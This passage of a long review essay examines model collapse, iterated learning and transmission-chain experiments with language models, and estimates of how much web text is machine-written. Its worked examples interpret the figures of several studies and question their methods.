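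Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most severe forecasts depend on unrealistic assumptions, above all that each new model is trained only on the previous one's output. They say developers use more computing power and more, better-filtered data each time, and add synthetic text to existing text instead of replacing it. They therefore don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this is partly a defence of their own results, but the objection to full replacement is sound because existing web text isn't deleted after a model is trained.

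They are less reassuring about diversity, because they expect models to lose some rare items and some whole categories, and say that nobody knows how many or how fast. They add that research comparing replacement with accumulation had focused almost entirely on error. In the simplest drift model, accumulation preserves nearly all of a pool's diversity, but that model leaves out the low temperatures and filters that made text more uniform in the experiments.

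### One percent of synthetic data

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that collapse can occur even if only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, which seems to contradict the accumulation experiments. The paper uses "collapse" to mean that, beyond some point, adding more data no longer improves the model.

Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from a list of features. With far more examples than features, the error is approximately

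σ²d/n + p²c²

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of training examples, and σ² is the amount of random noise. p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² measures how much synthetic examples differ on average from real ones. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second does not change.

Suppose there are 100 features and σ² and c² are both 1, a value of c² that Dohmatob and colleagues treat as very low quality. If 1 percent of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.01² × 1, or 0.0001. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01, a hundred times larger. The two terms become equal only at a million examples. If half the data were synthetic, the second term would be 0.25, which is 25 times the first term at 10,000 examples.

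A small share of synthetic data therefore sets a lower limit on error, but that limit can be negligible in practice. According to the paper's introduction, models trained on even small quantities of synthetic data can start to write "gibberish", but the theorem doesn't imply this. It doesn't imply a loss of diversity either, because a regression model predicts a single number, not text that could become less varied. The theorem also doesn't depend on models training on each other's output in a loop. "Synthetic" here means any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so human writing from a different century would count.

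The result is compatible with the accumulation experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. An error that settles at 0.0001 does neither. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on a mix of model-written children's stories and imitations by a smaller model. A larger share of imitations slowed the improvement from extra data, but the models had not yet reached the predicted plateau.

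### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (September 2026), the biologist Giorgio Gilestro retrained several kinds of small network on their own output and compared them with the Wright–Fisher model to measure how far they depart from pure drift.

Two networks that generated sequences lost diversity more slowly than the drift model predicts, because they smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to items they had never seen. A network that generated images lost diversity faster than predicted, because it sharpened the distribution by concentrating on the most common items. Gilestro could reproduce either bias by adding a single setting to the drift model, a random mutation rate for smoothing or a temperature for sharpening.

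Smoothing keeps a pool varied but doesn't preserve the original mix. Suppose the travel guide templates have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a network writes 5 percent of its guides in a template chosen with equal probability from ten, seven of which no person has used. After one round, the sum of squared shares falls from 0.46 to about 0.42, so the pool looks more diverse, but 3.5 percent of the guides now follow invented templates. Gilestro found that counting the surviving items made smoothing networks look healthier than they were, because a network can keep every item and still get the proportions badly wrong.

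Gilestro trained the image network on thirty kinds of handwritten digit, ten numerals in three stroke thicknesses. With sharpening and no real data, the network produced only one kind after fifteen generations. When real digits made up about 10 percent of each generation's data, it still produced all thirty.

According to Gilestro, the number of real examples, not their share, also matters for rare items. If one human travel guide in 10,000 uses a certain template, a sample of 10,000 new human guides has only a 63 percent chance of containing it. The topic of the real data matters too. In a simulation with ten topics, real data on a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over all ten preserved 7 percent.

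It is unclear whether large language models are biased toward smoothing or sharpening their own text when they are repeatedly trained on it. Gilestro's study used language models to test what happens when developers combine models by averaging their parameters, not to test the effect of repeated training. The bias may also depend on how people generate text from a model. The same network can produce a wide range of continuations at a temperature of 1 and almost none of the rarer ones under beam search.

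### Several models in one loop

The text experiments so far each follow a single line of models, but many different models write text on the web. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round of training, they pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written, then redivided it for the next round.

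A single model had the lowest perplexity on real text only at the start, when all the models were learning from the original articles, and then quickly got worse. The group of four had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. The group of sixteen started badly and improved over time. With larger models, a single model deteriorated more, and the advantage of having several grew. Adding 10 percent real text or raising the temperature also helped, but less than increasing the number of models.

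Hodel and West suggest that different models correct each other's errors. Another possible explanation is that each model stays closer to the pretrained model it started from, because each of sixteen models sees only a sixteenth of the text and so gets much less training in each round. Training a single model on a sixteenth of the text would help to separate the two explanations.

The models in each group were also much more alike than a mixture of GPT, Claude and Gemini models would be. They were copies of one base model, either OPT or GPT-2, and differed only in the random part of the same collection they were trained on. The researchers measured perplexity, so the results don't show whether the pooled text stayed diverse.

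*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) combined models that describe images and models that draw them, and found that adding more models could make collapse worse. This did not happen when the added models had been trained on human data and received no further training. The result fits the theory in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* that collapse spreads through training data from unstable sources, since a model that never changes can't pass on a growing error.

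Pooling may also do little to preserve the rarest phrases. Suppose that one model in ten still uses an old idiom, once in 100,000 texts. In the ten models' combined output, the idiom appears once in a million texts. It is therefore ten times less likely to appear in the training data of a new model trained on the pool than in that of one trained only on the model that kept it. But a new model trained on one of the ten at random has only a one-in-ten chance of getting the model that kept the idiom. Gilestro proves that these effects cancel for sufficiently rare items, while more common items are more likely to survive with pooling.

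### Selection without an audience

In most of these experiments, no one reads the text, so it doesn't have to attract attention to reach the next model. Phrases compete only in the sense that their shares must add up to 100 percent. If a stock opening grows from 20 to 40 percent of all stories, the combined share of other openings must fall from 80 to 60 percent, even if beam search caused the growth. A loss of diversity in such an experiment is evidence about training and sampling, and doesn't support the claim that memes crowd each other out.

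Some designs include selection. The acceptability filter that Guo and colleagues used made stories more uniform, but it applied a fixed standard to each text, regardless of how many similar texts there were. In Gilestro's simulation, agents scored well only by agreeing with one another, and they converged on a wrong answer. Selection there favoured common answers, but Gilestro acknowledges that the outcome follows from the scoring rule.

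*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) shows both selection and drift. Hintze built tiny models that output a "genome", a string of text that is both the program for training the next model and the text that model learns to reproduce. Errors in the output act as mutations. In one line of models, Hintze selected for a 64-letter section of the genome that controls a player in a simple block-catching game. The player's score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1 in 107 steps.

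Content deteriorated when Hintze did not select for it. Another lineage of models carried an abridged story by Ambrose Bierce, which lost its title and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes over 300 steps. This was probably not pure drift, because the experiment rewarded copying that used fewer resources, and a shorter story takes fewer to copy. In a third lineage, 26 of 100 lines of trivia changed. This kind of deterioration does not necessarily make text more uniform. If fifty lineages each garbled the story differently, their versions would become less alike.

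Hintze also had 100 models compete for 100 places in each generation. After 16 generations, every model that could still reproduce carried the same two mutations, both of which made copying more accurate. Competition did make the population more uniform in those parts of the genome. But the models succeeded by copying themselves reliably, which has little to do with whether people would share a phrase or read a page.

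To test competition for attention, researchers could run three chains with the same models and the same number of texts kept in each round. In the first, they would choose the texts at random. In the second, readers would rate each text on its own, and researchers would keep the highest-rated. In the third, readers would see many texts together and have time for only a few. If the second chain lost more diversity than the first, readers' preferences would be responsible. Only a difference between the second and third would point to competition for attention. The third chain could lose more diversity than the second or less, since readers who see ten similar stories side by side may well choose a different kind of story.

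## Transmission experiments with people and with models

Most retraining experiments leave out the people who read texts on the web and decide what to do with them. Psychologists have long studied human copying with transmission chains, in which each participant receives the previous participant's version of something and passes on their own, as in the game of telephone. In one kind of chain, iterated learning, participants learn a system such as a small language from examples, then produce the examples for the next learner. Researchers now run such chains with language models in place of people, which helps show how far theories of human culture apply to machine text.

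### What learners add

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes mathematically which languages a chain of learners ends up speaking. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability they give each possible language before hearing any sentences. They then hear sentences from the previous learner, revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule, choose a language and produce sentences for the next learner. If learners choose at random in proportion to the revised probabilities, the chance that a learner late in the chain speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, regardless of the chain's first language or how many sentences each learner hears.

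Suppose there are two languages, A and B. A learner who hears A ends up speaking B 10 percent of the time, and one who hears B ends up speaking A 30 percent of the time. The long-run probability of A is

0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75

and each generation closes 40 percent of the remaining gap.

Convergence of this kind can make a collection of chains more or less varied, depending on whether the learners' prior is broader or narrower than the starting mix. If a thousand separate chains all start with A, about a quarter of them will eventually have B, so variety increases. If half start with A and half with B, the sum of squared shares rises from 0.5 to 0.625, so variety decreases.

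If learners instead always choose the most probable language, the amount of data matters as well as the prior, and a slight preference can become nearly universal. A language model that always takes the most likely word is loosely like these learners, while one that samples its words is more like learners who sample a language. For the prior alone to determine the outcome, each learner must also hear only one predecessor, and the world being described must have no influence on the language. Neither condition holds for a model trained on the web, which learns from millions of people writing about real places.

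Experiments with people broadly support the theory. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had participants learn how one quantity depended on another, each from the previous person's answers, and the chains settled on the relationships that people find natural. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, people learned a miniature language for scenes of moving animals. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, even though each person had only a weak bias against it. A language can lose unpredictable variation and still keep several variants, for example if it has two plural endings but each noun always takes the same one.

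The easiest language to learn would have one word for everything. Linguists call such a language degenerate, because nobody can use it to tell one thing from another. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) argue from simulations and laboratory experiments that languages have structure because they must be both easy to learn and useful for communication. Their theory predicts that languages shaped by learning alone become degenerate. But according to Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), the laboratory study compared two groups that both communicated. In one, pairs communicated and then passed their language to new pairs. In the other, the same pairs kept communicating with each other. This comparison therefore can't show what learning does by itself.

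If the theory extends to machine-generated text, writing that has to inform readers should keep distinctions that other writing loses. For example, a travel guide published only to carry advertisements has little need to distinguish one town from another.

Artificial languages can gain structure and lose distinctions as language models use them. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef gave language models a random vocabulary for coloured shapes and had them communicate with it. They also ran six chains of eight generations. In one of the resulting languages, the ending of a word usually showed how many objects there were, but the word "ginupepi" meant two objects of a certain shape in any of the three colours.

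### Passing a text from model to model

In *iterated learning*, each participant learns a system, but in most chains of language models each model only rewrites a text. Because the models' parameters never change, these experiments test how models rewrite a text and don't test what they learn from it.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, asked ChatGPT to shorten stories from five earlier studies of people, then to shorten its own summaries. Each experiment had five chains, and most chains had three steps. Like people, ChatGPT tended to keep details that were negative, social, threatening or in line with gender stereotypes. Threats, such as a shoe that might cause sprained ankles, had an estimated advantage of 52 percentage points, while details that fitted stereotypes had an advantage of only 6. In one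 story, a man took an old woman's bag, and the summaries usually made him a thief rather than a helper.

Most of the change happened in the first summary. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that the chain was not needed to reveal the biases, which they attribute to the human writing in ChatGPT's training data. The model presumably learned them from people who liked to write about threats and gossip. That is cultural transmission, but it happened during training, before the chain began.

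People's retellings keep changing for longer than ChatGPT's. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) compared three successive retellings of 116 stories. At each step, 55 to 60 percent of people's words and concepts were new, whereas ChatGPT changed little after its first retelling. One story was about a lonely man who bored his neighbours with politics while his wife was away looking after their grandchild. By the third human retelling, the couple were fighting over politics and the wife preferred to be with the child. ChatGPT's third version still had an older man, often alone, whose neighbours declined to chat because of work.

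Some of this difference comes from the procedure. People read a story on one page and retold it from memory on the next, but ChatGPT had the text in its prompt. A person who could copy from the page would surely invent less. The human chains also used 348 different people, while the ChatGPT chains used one model through several accounts.

### Attraction without selection

The anthropologist Dan Sperber's cultural attraction theory offers an explanation for such likeness that doesn't require competition. As *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the theory starts from the observation that people transform what they pass on, and that some transformations are more likely than others. If many different starting points tend to change towards the same form, that form is an attractor. Selection makes a form common because it leaves more copies than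 its rivals, but attraction can make a form common even if every item leaves exactly one copy, because the copies change towards that form.

Perez and colleagues looked for attractors in chains of 50 steps. They used six models, 20 human texts and three tasks: rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it, or continuing it. With five runs of each combination, this makes 1,800 chains. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, then fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

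final = I + s × initial

The attractor is at I / (1 − s), where the final and initial values are equal, and its strength is 1 − |s|. Suppose the line for length has I = 300 characters and s = 0.4. The attractor is then at 500 characters, with a strength of 0.6. A text of 1,000 characters would have 700 after one chain and 580 after a second.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text, presumably because an open-ended task leaves more room for a model's own tendencies. It was stronger for toxicity, which quickly fell close to zero, than for the other properties. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them, so attractors differ between models.

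A line with a slope below 1 describes the average, and individual texts may end up far from it, so the slope doesn't prove that texts become alike. In chains of two Llama models, positivity ended up with two peaks, one at high positivity and one at low. The single attractor that the method calculates could lie between them, where there were few texts. Two texts can also have the same length and toxicity without sharing a sentence.

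Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found attraction in longer chains and with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, they gave the model the same instruction to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. In one study, they wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners that gave the same facts with different degrees of certainty, from very hesitant to absolute. They ran 100 chains from each text. The texts' certainty began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The hesitant texts became more confident and the confident ones more hesitant, until the group averages were within 0.6 points of each other, around 4.4.

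Ghafouri and Ferrara report that variance fell by 98.5 percent, but this figure covers only the averages of the ten groups, and texts within each group still differed. Their F statistic for the final differences between groups (18.05, with 100 chains per group) implies that the total variance among the 1,000 final texts was about 6.5 times the variance of the averages, so total variance fell by roughly 90 percent. It fell because texts at both extremes became moderate. Each text had a single successor at every step, so moderate texts did not leave more copies than the rest, and selection was not responsible.

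Other results depend more on the instruction. In a 195-word news article with 26 marked details, about nine details survived and the text shrank to about 50 words. The name of the city always survived, while quotations and expressions of doubt soon disappeared. Such omissions are to be expected when the instruction is to share the important parts. Ghafouri and Ferrara also report that when a text contains several arguments, the strong ones survive while weaker but valid ones disappear. This is closer to competition as Dawkins described it, because the arguments in a shrinking message share limited space. If the same weak argument lasted longer in a text of its own, that would be clear evidence of competition.

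Repeated rewriting doesn't always reduce variety within a chain. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase sentences 50 times. When the models always chose the likeliest word, they usually ended up repeating themselves. One alternated indefinitely between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." When the models instead chose words at random, weighted by probability, they produced many more distinct sentences. But Geng and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a new sentence, and a chain can keep rewording much the same thought.

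### A test on model collapse

The rewriting chains involve no retraining. Guo, Wu and Yiu retrained models in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (May 2026), which tests predictions from iterated learning on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They began with 50,000 human passages of 100 to 300 tokens. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these continuations. That copy then wrote the next generation's text.

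Guo, Wu and Yiu compared three filters. The first kept every passage, the second kept a random 70 percent, and the third kept the 70 percent that a larger model scored highest. The larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary would preserve its meaning. They treat this quality filter as a substitute for the need to communicate.

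Their main measure is how systematically form matches meaning. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The nurse handed a cup to her patient" have the same grammatical form and similar meanings, because in both, someone passes something to someone else. The researchers measured how much many pairs of sentences differed in meaning and in form, then calculated the rank correlation between the two differences. A high score means that sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar forms. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2. Its last column shows the variety of grammatical constructions as entropy, which is higher when a text uses more constructions more evenly.

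| Filter | Match at start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Construction variety at generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 3.14 bits |
| Random 70 percent | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 3.21 bits |
| Best 70 percent | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 4.28 bits |

Without a quality filter, the match first rose and then fell. Mistral's match also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, before falling to 0.34. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only a decline. They propose that learning first makes language more regular and then, without any need to communicate, removes useful distinctions too.

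A simpler explanation for the early rise is that the models cleaned up messy human text. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial passages that were already perfectly regular. The match rose again, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. That increase is small, given that final scores in the main experiment differed by up to 0.04 between runs. According to the published algorithm, the original model writes the first generation without training on the starting passages, so it is unclear how their regularity reached the chain, except perhaps through the prompts. The evidence for the later fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the early rise.

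The quality filter clearly made a difference, but perhaps not by imitating communication. It scored each passage separately, and no reader replied to the passage or acted on it. Any filter that removes incoherent text might work as well. The filter's criterion does seem to matter, though. In the story experiment with OPT-350M, discarding the texts that software rated least acceptable as English made diversity fall faster, whereas here a filter for recoverable information slowed the loss. The experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

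Rare constructions disappeared first. After ten generations without a filter, the rarest quarter of the 50 constructions kept 32 percent of their original entropy, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and clefts, such as "It was Mary who called", disappeared early, while simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted. Guo, Wu and Yiu suggest that models are worse at constructions that depend on context. But these constructions are also rare, and drift would remove the rarest first too. A construction's frequency accounts for about half of the variation in how long it lasted (a correlation of 0.73).

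The change in verbs is harder to explain by drift. The share of regular forms in a controlled set of English verbs rose from 62 to 87 percent, and the models wrote "wringed" and "swimmed". These forms are so rare in human writing that they can hardly have spread through copying. The models must have produced them by applying the regular pattern, which is attraction in Sperber's sense.

#### Five runs and a fresh start each time

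Each condition had five runs with different random seeds. All five unfiltered LLaMA-2 runs ended with a match between 0.29 and 0.33, so the drop from 0.41 isn't due to one odd run. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that, with so few runs, their nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contain the true value only about 81 to 83 percent of the time. More runs would fix that, but they would not show whether other models behave the same way, because the experiments used only two models, both from 2023.

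Starting from the same model each time isolates the effect of the data and fits the theory, in which every learner has the same prior. It also makes the experiment less like the web. The original model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, so each generation started with words and constructions that the previous generation's text had lost, which could slow the decline. But the same model also applied the same biases ten times, which could speed the decline, whereas on the web the next model may come from another company and have different biases. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

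#### The Zipf exponent

Guo, Wu and Yiu also report a fall in the Zipf exponent, which they interpret as the loss of rare words. Zipf's law says that the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to

1 / r^α

where r is its rank, with 1 for the commonest word, and α is the exponent. In the unfiltered LLaMA-2 runs, α fell from 1.07 to 0.82. By this formula, the commonest word was at first 11.7 times as frequent as the tenth (10^1.07), and later only 6.6 times (10^0.82). A lower exponent therefore means that the remaining words are more evenly used, which is the opposite of concentration on a few.

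The exponent alone is not evidence that the text has lost rare words. If the fitted curves were exact over the whole vocabulary, the sum of squared word shares would fall from about 0.025 to 0.003, and the text would count as more diverse. The curves can't be exact, though, because the first implies that the most common word makes up about 13 percent of all text, roughly twice the real share of "the" in English.

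The vocabulary count is much better evidence. The number of different words in use fell by half, from 28,412 to 14,209. With the quality filter it was 22,847, even though that filter left fewer passages. The texts therefore lost many words but, if the fit is roughly right, used the remaining ones more evenly.

### What the copied unit is

The copied unit differs between these experiments. In a telephone chain, a model rewrites a document. In retraining, the next model learns how often words and constructions occur and then writes new documents, so no document needs to survive. Developers can also copy a model by duplicating its parameters, which preserves all of its habits. None of these units corresponds exactly to the picture templates that Coscia studied. Article templates come closest, but the chain experiments seldom measure them.

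The same text can look novel or repetitive depending on whether one counts paragraphs or sentences. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rephrase 450 whole paragraphs, an exact paragraph rarely recurred within 50 steps, but individual sentences often did.

### Copies of each other or of one source

Two travel guides may have the same opening because one descends from the other or because the same model wrote both. The chain experiments show that a common source can produce strong similarity. Ghafouri and Ferrara's thousand chains about sweeteners had no contact with each other, yet reached nearly the same level of confidence.

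Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same with stories in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* A chain of people or AI agents planned, wrote, reviewed and revised each story. Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative, but all-AI stories from the same prompt were more alike in meaning than all-human stories were. They were alike because the agents brought similar ideas to the same prompt. The AI stories can't have been copies of each other, since no story passed from one chain to another.

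Descent is hard to prove from the texts alone. Scholars trace a manuscript's history through shared mistakes because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently, but two runs of the same model may well do so. A better test would be to give the prompt to a model that finished training before the first guide appeared. If it often wrote the same opening, there would be no need to suppose that the second guide came from the first.

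Common source and descent can also combine. Pages that one model wrote in bulk may share a phrase because they have a common source, and a later model may then learn the phrase from them by descent. A million apparent copies of the phrase may therefore reflect one model's tendency to produce it, transmitted only once.

### Fidelity, variety and choice

Models copy more faithfully than people, which makes them better replicators in one respect. Dawkins worried that people change ideas too much for memes to resemble genes, but ChatGPT repeated its first summary with few changes. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 50-step chain in which a story stayed the same for stretches between bursts of change. Faithful copying lets a form last, but selection also needs variation. If most changes happen in the first step and lead towards the same result, later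 selection has few variants to choose from.

The number of independent transmitters may matter more than the number of texts. Replacing one AI agent with a person increased the diversity of the stories Li and colleagues collected, depending on the person's role. People who planned a story or made the final revisions added more diversity than those who drafted or reviewed it. When people did the planning, the stories were as creative as those written by AI alone, and the added diversity remained after the later AI stages. A different person planned each story, so the ideas in the prompts no longer came from a single source. Geng and colleagues also got more varied sentences by alternating the instructions they gave one model, though some sentences still recurred.

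In the simplest chains, every text goes to the next participant, so nobody chooses what to pass on. On the web, people choose prompts, discard drafts and share pages, and models increasingly make some of these choices. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models choosing between comparable items chose the one described by a model more often than people did. If models both write the variants and choose among them, their choices may reinforce the patterns in model writing. That would be selection, but it could favour text that reads like model prose in general rather than any particular phrase.

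### How far the analogy goes

The strongest case for treating machine text as culture is that, through retraining, each model learns from earlier texts and produces texts that later models can learn from. Iterated learning requires nothing else, so small biases can add up over generations even if the learners aren't human and have no goals. Iterated learning also explains results that simple drift does not, such as why models write "wringed" instead of "wrung" and why filtering for informative text preserves structure when random filtering doesn't.

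The case against treating AI slop as a population of memes is strongest for bulk output, because a single pass through a model can produce many of the features its pages share. Calling the phrases on those pages successful memes would confuse how often a model ran with how often anyone copied something. People who retell a story also differ in memory, interests and motives, whereas copies of one model share the same parameters.

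Attraction, rather than competition among memes, could explain why training data becomes more uniform. If phrases compete, their success should depend on which other phrases are present. If attraction is responsible, a model should turn varied inputs into similar outputs even when each text is alone in its chain, as Gemini did with the texts about sweeteners. In that case, adding more phrases to the pool would do little to keep it varied, but adding models or people with different habits could help a lot.

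## Measurements of the live web: how much machine text, where, and how alike

Transmission chains and retraining experiments show what could happen to text under conditions researchers chose. To learn what has happened on the web, researchers have to sample pages, estimate how many contain machine text, and compare the pages with one another. They now have detailed estimates of how much machine text there is, though these disagree widely, and much less evidence on how alike the pages are.

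### Counting pages with an imperfect detector

Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives going back to 2019. They left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text because detectors do badly on short passages.

Simply counting the pages a detector flags gives the wrong answer, because every detector flags some human writing and misses some machine writing. Suppose a detector flags 5 percent of human pages and 75 percent of AI pages, and flags 26 percent of a sample. The true share of AI pages is then

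(0.26 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.30

Visokay and colleagues extended this correction to account for uncertainty in the error rates and let them vary between kinds of page. To measure false alarms, they ran their main detector, Open Pangram, on crawls from before 2022, when the web contained almost no machine text. It flagged 4.5 percent of pages entirely in English and 28.5 percent of pages mixing English with another language. To measure how much machine text it missed, they tested it on collections of text of known origin. It caught about 72 percent of the AI-generated English text in collections it had not trained on, but only 36 percent in other languages.

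These catch rates are the weakest part of the estimate. The machine text in those collections came largely from models of around 2023, while Open Pangram was trained on the output of newer models and detects that output almost perfectly. If it catches 90 percent of the English text that models now produce, the true figures for English pages are about a fifth lower than the estimates. The correction also allows the catch rate to change only once, at the start of 2022. Reported growth accelerated from 4.6 percentage points a year before 2025 to 8.1 since, but part of that acceleration comes from the detector if it has gradually become better suited to the text people publish.

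Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. In their fitted model, Binoculars was hardly more likely to flag an AI page than a human one, so the result depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. Their 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent seems too narrow given these doubts.

### All pages and new pages

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 archive, and it flagged 10 percent. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8 percent for pages entirely in English a month later.

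Both teams used the same archive and the same detector, and neither team fully explains the gap between their estimates. Visokay and colleagues object that Pew did not correct its figure for errors, but a correction would not change it much. Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of the pages in Pew's samples from before ChatGPT. If we take that as the false positive rate and assume the detector catches 72 percent of machine text, the formula above raises Pew's figure from 10 percent to 13 percent.

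Differences in procedure may matter more. Visokay and colleagues set the detector to flag pages more readily, as its higher false-alarm rate shows, so it probably caught more light machine editing. They also excluded short pages and gave the detector only the main text. According to its methodology, Pew Research Center used all the body text, so menus and footers could dilute a machine-written article. Running both procedures on the same pages would show how much each difference contributes.

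Estimates for new pages are higher. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, used three detectors on 55,400 English articles published since 2020. About 36 percent of new articles were primarily AI-generated a year after ChatGPT's release, and the share has stayed close to 50 percent since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) presented this plateau as a sign that AI content had not taken over the web.

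However, the AI-generated share of all pages can grow even if the AI-generated share of new pages stays constant. Suppose the web has 100 pages, 10 of them AI-generated, and gains 20 pages a year, half of them AI-generated. The AI-generated share of all pages rises from 10 percent to 17, 21 and 25 percent over three years. It continues to rise toward 50 percent, more slowly each year.

This makes Graphite's plateau hard to reconcile with the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues report. If the AI share of new pages is constant, the AI share of all pages should grow more slowly over time. That growth could still speed up if people published more pages each year, used models to rewrite old pages, or used them more for pages that aren't articles. Graphite counted only articles and lists that carry a publication date and a label identifying them as articles to search engines, which leaves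 out most shop pages and business home pages. A change in the detector's catch rate could also explain the discrepancy.

Publication dates are a problem in the Pew Research Center data too. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, 35 percent showed signs of AI authorship, but only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. Pew notes that its figure agrees with another study's estimate of 35 percent for new websites in mid-2025. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure averages over all pages dated from December 2022 to July 2026, including months when hardly anyone published machine text.

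### Small sites and large platforms

Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. Machine text was least common in the top tier, at 11.6 percent of pages. This tier has about 900 sites, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. In the lowest tier, which contains nine-tenths of all sites, 27.5 percent of pages were machine text. The difference hardly changed when they adjusted for language, page length and type of web address.

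The two lowest tiers hold 70.5 percent of the pages and supplied 78.8 percent of the growth in machine text since December 2021. If the growth had been even, they would have supplied roughly 70 percent of it. Machine text is spreading almost everywhere, and somewhat faster among small sites.

The owners of these sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Many of them may have asked a model to write or tidy a page about a real business. If many roofers make the same request, their pages may end up much the same.

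The share of pages containing machine text also varies by type of web address. Visokay and colleagues estimate it at 29.5 percent for .com, 14.6 percent for .org, and about 6 percent for .edu and .gov. Bestvater and colleagues found the same order, at about a third of these levels or less. Visokay and colleagues also cite a summer 2025 audit of American newspapers that found signs of AI use in about 9 percent of articles, mostly in small local papers.

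A crawler therefore collects a different mixture of pages from the one a reader sees. Averaged over all the crawls, the top tier holds about 4 percent of pages, but somebody following links at random would spend about 30 percent of their time there. These figures mostly leave out social media, because Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login or on sites that block crawlers. On Reddit, original titles helped links to little-known sites more than links to central ones, but machine text is most common on little-known sites.

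### Em dashes and "delve"

Bestvater and colleagues also counted several habits of AI writing in pages published since ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words in the first half of each year. The "AI words" are 27 words, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal".

| Feature | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
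| AI words | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The AI words doubled in frequency within a year and then levelled off, while em dashes became more common only in 2025. One explanation is that successive models differ in how often they use these words and em dashes. The early figures are rough because few pages in the 2023 samples had a publication date after November 2022. The word list also contains ordinary words such as "key" and "significant".

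A writing habit can spread without making text more uniform. If a rare punctuation mark becomes twice as common, the mix of punctuation becomes slightly more varied, at least until the mark starts to displace others. Researchers therefore have to compare whole pages to measure homogenisation.

### Similarity in meaning and in style

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with pages from the Internet Archive. For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, they sampled newly archived English pages, taking at most one per site. By the end of the period, a commercial version of Pangram classified about 35 percent of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

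Web pages were more similar in meaning, on average, in months with more machine text (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). Each month's average comes from comparing the embeddings of pairs of pages from that month. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

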